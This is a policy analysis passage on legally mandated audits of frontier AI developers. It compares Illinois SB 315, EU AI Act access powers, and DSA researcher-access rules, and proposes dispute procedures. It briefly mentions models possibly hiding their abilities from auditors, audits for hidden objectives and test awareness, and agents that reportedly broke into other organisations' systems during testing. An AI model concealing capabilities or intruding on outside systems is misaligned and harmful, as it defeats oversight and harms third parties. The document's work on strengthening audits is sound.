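Every audit described so far went ahead because the developer agreed to it. A law can make audits compulsory, but it must then specify who picks the auditor, what the auditor may examine, who reads the findings, and what happens when the developer says a request would expose a trade secret. Illinois leaves most of these decisions to the developer, while the EU's AI Act gives most of them to the European Commission.

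### Illinois: an audit with the developer's redactions

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315, limits this duty to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how it measures and reduces catastrophic risks. From January 2028, each must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has done so.

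The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. In return, the developer may require the auditor to work on site, sign a confidentiality agreement, and refrain from taking notes or copying documents.

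These terms resemble those that embedded auditors have already accepted, but the Act doesn't require the restrictions to be reasonable. A developer could put thousands of pages in a locked room, forbid notes, and argue that it had given full access. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) advises developers to write their security rules into the auditor's contract well in advance. An auditor should negotiate these rules before signing, because the Act provides no procedure for challenging them later.

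The Act also doesn't define "materials". Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons. An auditor can check from records and interviews whether staff ran the tests. If the auditor suspects the model hid its abilities and wants to fine-tune a copy to find out, the developer could reply that a model isn't a "material", or that checking compliance doesn't require new experiments. Nobody will know which reading is right until a court or the state's attorney general takes a position.

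Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction. Officials who request the report receive the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

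Legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain some full reports, because the Act exempts the auditor's notes and any unredacted copies officials hold from public-records requests. This addresses one of the developers' seven worries, that a regulator might have to hand their secrets to anyone who asked, but it doesn't stop a court from demanding the same papers in a lawsuit. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably seek it in court. But the attorney general would need grounds for suspicion to bring a case, and the best grounds might be in the redacted passages.

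The auditor's overall verdict should survive redaction, since it would be hard to argue that "the company did not substantially comply" is a trade secret. The company could more easily withhold the reasons for the verdict on trade-secret grounds.

The penalties are weak too. A developer that fails to have an audit done can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations. The Act doesn't list obstructing the auditor as a violation. The attorney general could argue that an obstructed audit isn't the audit the Act requires, but even if that argument succeeded, the $1 million maximum for a first violation is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, and a developer that believed an audit would expose secrets worth billions would pay it.

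### What California and New York left out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require similar frameworks but no audits, though earlier versions of both bills did require them. According to a committee analysis by the California State Assembly, a 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill would have required annual audit reports to go to the attorney general.

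The remaining duty is to describe how the company uses outside assessors. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, which the office must keep confidential. These summaries give officials some information about models that customers never see, but the developers write them and nobody independent checks them.

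New York and Illinois can both penalise a developer for breaking its own framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised auditors employee-like access, and if a company wrote that promise into its framework, both states could enforce it. The same rule gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep such promises out of the framework or word them vaguely.

### The European Commission's power to demand access

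*Article 92* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its developer is complying, if documents alone can't show this, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The demand must state its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for refusing.

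A second text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), has been in force since 10 August 2026 and explains what access the Commission can request. This may include the model's weights, the machines that host it, and everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission can also ask to "inspect and modify the system state" while the model runs, which seems to cover reading and steering activations. It can set a minimum connection speed, which is useful because a developer could otherwise comply with a demand by offering an interface too slow to finish the tests.

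The auditor's secrets also get some protection. The Commission may order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. This would greatly benefit an auditor with private test questions, but the same logs help a developer catch a dishonest auditor. A better order might let the developer record how much data leaves the system, but not the questions.

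Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check their security and consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem for groups such as METR, whose experience comes largely from working with developers, although the rule doesn't automatically exclude them. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides, and it may dismiss the expert if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that they don't meet the criteria.

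Once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, it can also make a company justify its claims of secrecy:

1. The company identifies each passage it considers secret.
2. It supports the claim separately for each document, and supplies a redacted version with a short description of every cut.
3. If it doesn't do this by the deadline, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.
4. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, or finds an overriding interest in disclosure, it gives the company a week to object. It can then issue a reasoned decision, and must wait at least another week before disclosing anything.

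In Illinois, the developer makes the cuts and explains them, and no procedure exists for anyone to overrule it.

The Regulation also protects secrets that the accused company shouldn't see. A developer facing a fine has a right to examine the evidence, which might include a competitor's documents. The Commission can show those documents in full to named outside lawyers and technical experts, who may not pass them on. Until three years after the investigation ends, any of them who goes to work for the developer or a competitor must tell the Commission. An audit law could use the same arrangement. In the Gemini trial, Google couldn't check AVERI's grading without seeing the questions, but outside experts bound by similar terms could have checked it on Google's behalf.

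The Regulation doesn't specify how the Commission must protect the weights or where they must stay, and it doesn't mention enclaves. Each decision sets its own technical conditions, so officials could ask for a copy of the weights or specify an enclave on the developer's premises. Article 78 of the AI Act, on confidentiality, does require authorities to ask only for data they strictly need and to protect it with adequate security. A developer worried about spies will find that less reassuring than a rule that the weights never leave its building.

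### How the EU has used these powers

The first real test may come from the summer's hacking incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. But according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It apparently hasn't yet demanded access to a model in these cases.

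Stanciuc also describes a legal doubt that could limit the access power. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. If the exemption covers models still in development, the Commission might be able to inspect a chatbot that millions of people use but not the more capable model that only the developer's staff can use. Embedded auditors have found some of their most useful evidence on internal models.

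The EU's voluntary Code of Practice covers routine outside audits. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must have independent auditors assess their models unless a model is comparable to one already shown to be safe, or the developer can't find a qualified auditor after reasonable efforts. Developers could use the second exception to avoid audits. A developer that offers two days of API access and demands a veto over publication may well find that no qualified auditor wants the job. The AI Office should examine the terms the developer offered before accepting that its efforts were reasonable.

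The Code's "appropriate" access can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues match these three phrases to their three access levels. On that reading, white-box access counts as innovative, so a developer could decline it for now and still claim to follow best practice. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that industry bodies objected even to the existing terms, calling the Code's external risk assessments "burdensome".

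### A precedent from social media

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) already gives researchers a procedure for requesting data that very large online platforms and search engines consider secret. A researcher studying, say, how a recommendation algorithm affects teenagers applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that the researcher is independent and can keep the data secure, then sends the platform a formal request, so the researcher doesn't have to bargain with the company.

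The platform has 15 days to ask for a change, and it can do so only on the grounds that it doesn't have access to the data or that providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. In either case it must propose another way to provide the data, or different data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

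The most valuable part of this procedure is the duty of a platform that claims a trade secret to propose an alternative. It might offer totals instead of individual records, or let the researcher work on its own servers. A delegated act, which the Commission adopted in 2025 to fill in the details, lets regulators require a secure processing environment, where researchers can analyse data under supervision without taking it away.

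This route for vetted researchers opened only in October 2025, and the best-known penalty so far concerns a related rule on data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million for three breaches, one of which was obstructing researchers' access to such data. The fine shows that refusing access can be expensive, but it came two years after the Commission opened its investigation. By then, an AI developer would probably have replaced the model an auditor wanted to test.

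Even the DSA's ordinary deadlines are too long for testing a model before release. One objection and one ruling can take 30 days, which is longer than the 20 business days (28 calendar days) that the Code of Practice suggests for an audit. The DSA was also designed for stored records. A researcher usually knows which records to request, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective may need to change the experiment every few hours.

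Cooley, another law firm, notes that the DSA separately requires large platforms to undergo independent audits. Those auditors must respect confidentiality, but under Article 37 this requirement must not adversely affect the audit. If Illinois added a similar sentence, it could fix much of the problem with its locked rooms.

| | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Commission evaluations | DSA Article 40 |
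|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsider | The developer | The Commission | A national regulator vets researchers who apply |
| What the outsider can get | "Materials reasonably necessary" to check compliance | Up to weights and employee-level access | Data relevant to systemic risks |
| Who settles a claim of secrecy | The Act doesn't say | The Commission | The regulator, after the platform proposes an alternative |
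| Who sees the unredacted material | The auditor and the developer | The Commission and its experts | The vetted researchers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of yearly sales |

### How approval turns into a veto

The enclave procedure described earlier runs code only after both sides have approved it. This works well when both want the audit to succeed and either can walk away. Under a legal duty, the auditor has to finish, but the developer may be better off if the audit fails, and can block it by refusing to approve the code.

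Without refusing outright, the developer could ask for a third rewrite of the scoring code, object that the results were too detailed, or say that some of its own code was too hard to open for inspection, as happened in the Gemini trial.

A law should preserve each side's right to review the other's code, because either program could leak the other side's secrets. Both sides should be able to object, but someone else should make the final decision.

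**Standard test environments** would prevent many disputes. A regulator could publish a program that loads any model, offers a fixed set of measurements, and releases a limited amount of output. Auditors could run anything within those limits without further approval. Developers would have to make each model compatible before release, when engineers can still do this easily, instead of discovering the problem during the audit. Charnock and colleagues similarly argue that shared standards would reduce the time spent negotiating terms. One example is AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. A standard environment is less useful for new techniques, though, and developers would probably lobby to keep the list of measurements short.

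A deadline only works if the law says what happens when the developer misses it. If silence counts as refusal, the developer can block the code by not responding. Treating silence as consent is risky too, because a rushed reviewer could miss a program that steals weights, and nobody could undo the theft. A reasonable compromise is to let the code run if the developer doesn't respond, but only on the developer's premises and under the strictest standard output limits.

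A regulator's ruling has the most authority, and the EU's rules mostly take this approach. But regulators can be slow and may not have staff who can judge whether a table of activations would reveal a layer's weights. The regulator may also have to see the secret to decide, which creates one more place it could leak from.

A neutral technical referee could read both sides' code under a duty of confidence and decide within days whether the proposed output was safe. An audit law could model this role on special masters, the experts American courts sometimes appoint to handle technical disputes in lawsuits. Since few qualified people are neutral, each side could strike a few names from a list, as parties often do when they choose an arbitrator.

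These methods work better together than separately:

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard request | The code runs automatically within the published limits | None needed |
| Objection to a non-standard request | The developer names the secret, explains how the output would reveal it, and proposes an alternative | 2 working days |
| Referee | An expert accepts the request, the alternative, or something in between | 3 working days |
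| Appeal | The regulator reviews the decision; the code waits only if running it could cause a leak that nobody could reverse | 5 working days |

The time limits are illustrative, but under them a whole dispute would take two weeks instead of the DSA's 30 days. For example, an auditor might want a score for test awareness on each of 10,000 prompts. The developer objects that so many individual scores could help someone reconstruct the activations, and offers to report only how many scores fall into each of ten ranges. The referee might accept the counts but add the 50 highest-scoring prompts, which the auditor needs to read. The audit could then continue the same week.

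A developer might still refuse to comply. Fines help if they are large enough, and the Commission can also keep a model off the market in urgent cases where it finds preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious harm. Financial auditing offers another remedy. When a company's managers prevent accountants from checking something important, the accountants can "disclaim" an opinion, so investors know that nobody has verified the accounts. An AI auditor could likewise report that the developer had blocked the test for hidden abilities, and the law could treat the related safety claim as unproven, so the developer would keep its secret but couldn't benefit from the claim.

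SB 315 partly does this by requiring the auditor's report to describe the methods used and the nature of the information reviewed. Readers could notice what was missing, unless the developer had redacted that part.

### Federal proposals in the United States

SB 315 lets a developer follow a designated federal law instead of the Illinois system, provided that the federal law requires substantially equivalent independent audits. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a government review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary, so it wouldn't meet that condition.

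The "Great American AI Act", a bipartisan discussion draft by two members of Congress, comes closer. DLA Piper explains that the federal government would license and supervise "independent verification organizations", which large developers would hire as auditors. Virginia has ordered its officials to study a similar system.

Licensing would answer one of the better arguments against compulsory audits, which is that the law might force a developer to admit a firm with poor security. The government could inspect an auditor's security before granting a licence and withdraw the licence after a leak. Licensing would do less about the veto, because a licensed auditor can still spend months arguing over what its code may output. A small number of licensed firms, each hired by the companies it audits, might also be reluctant to argue hard.

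### Naming a technology or setting a standard

A law could require audits to use secure enclaves, or it could state what any method must achieve and leave the choice of technology open. If the law named a technology, developers would know what to build and auditors would know what to ask for, so they would have less to argue about. The Code of Practice instead uses the word "appropriate", and people could disagree for years about what that means.

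But the technology changes faster than legislatures can update laws. If a law passed in early 2025 had named Intel's or AMD's enclaves, they would still have met its requirements after researchers forged their attestations with cheap equipment. The law would probably have left out zero-knowledge proofs, which became practical for large models in late 2026. It would also have made every audit depend on a few chipmakers.

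The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is flexible about safety measures in general, saying that appropriate measures will often be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The EU's Data Governance Act similarly defines a secure processing environment by what its operator can control, including whether users can display, store, download or export data. A supervised room, a remote server or an enclave could meet this definition.

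For an AI audit, a standard could require that:

- no one can take away enough data to rebuild a useful part of the model;
- the developer can't read private test questions or learn the results before the auditor does;
- both sides can verify which model and which code ran;
- a neutral person reviews any text or individual record before it leaves.

The first requirement can include a numerical limit. For example, total output from the audit could be capped at one-thousandth the size of the model's weights. For a model with 1,000 GB of weights, that would allow 1 GB, which is far more than most tests need. This limit wouldn't protect an idea that fits in a sentence, so the standard also needs the human review.

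A standard this general leaves room for argument about whether a particular machine meets it. The regulator could reduce that by keeping a public list of approved set-ups and revising it as soon as researchers publish a serious attack. A developer could propose an equally secure alternative, but couldn't refuse a listed set-up merely by calling it unsafe. The regulator would need to hire engineers to maintain the list. Without them, it would soon be approving machines that researchers already knew how to break.
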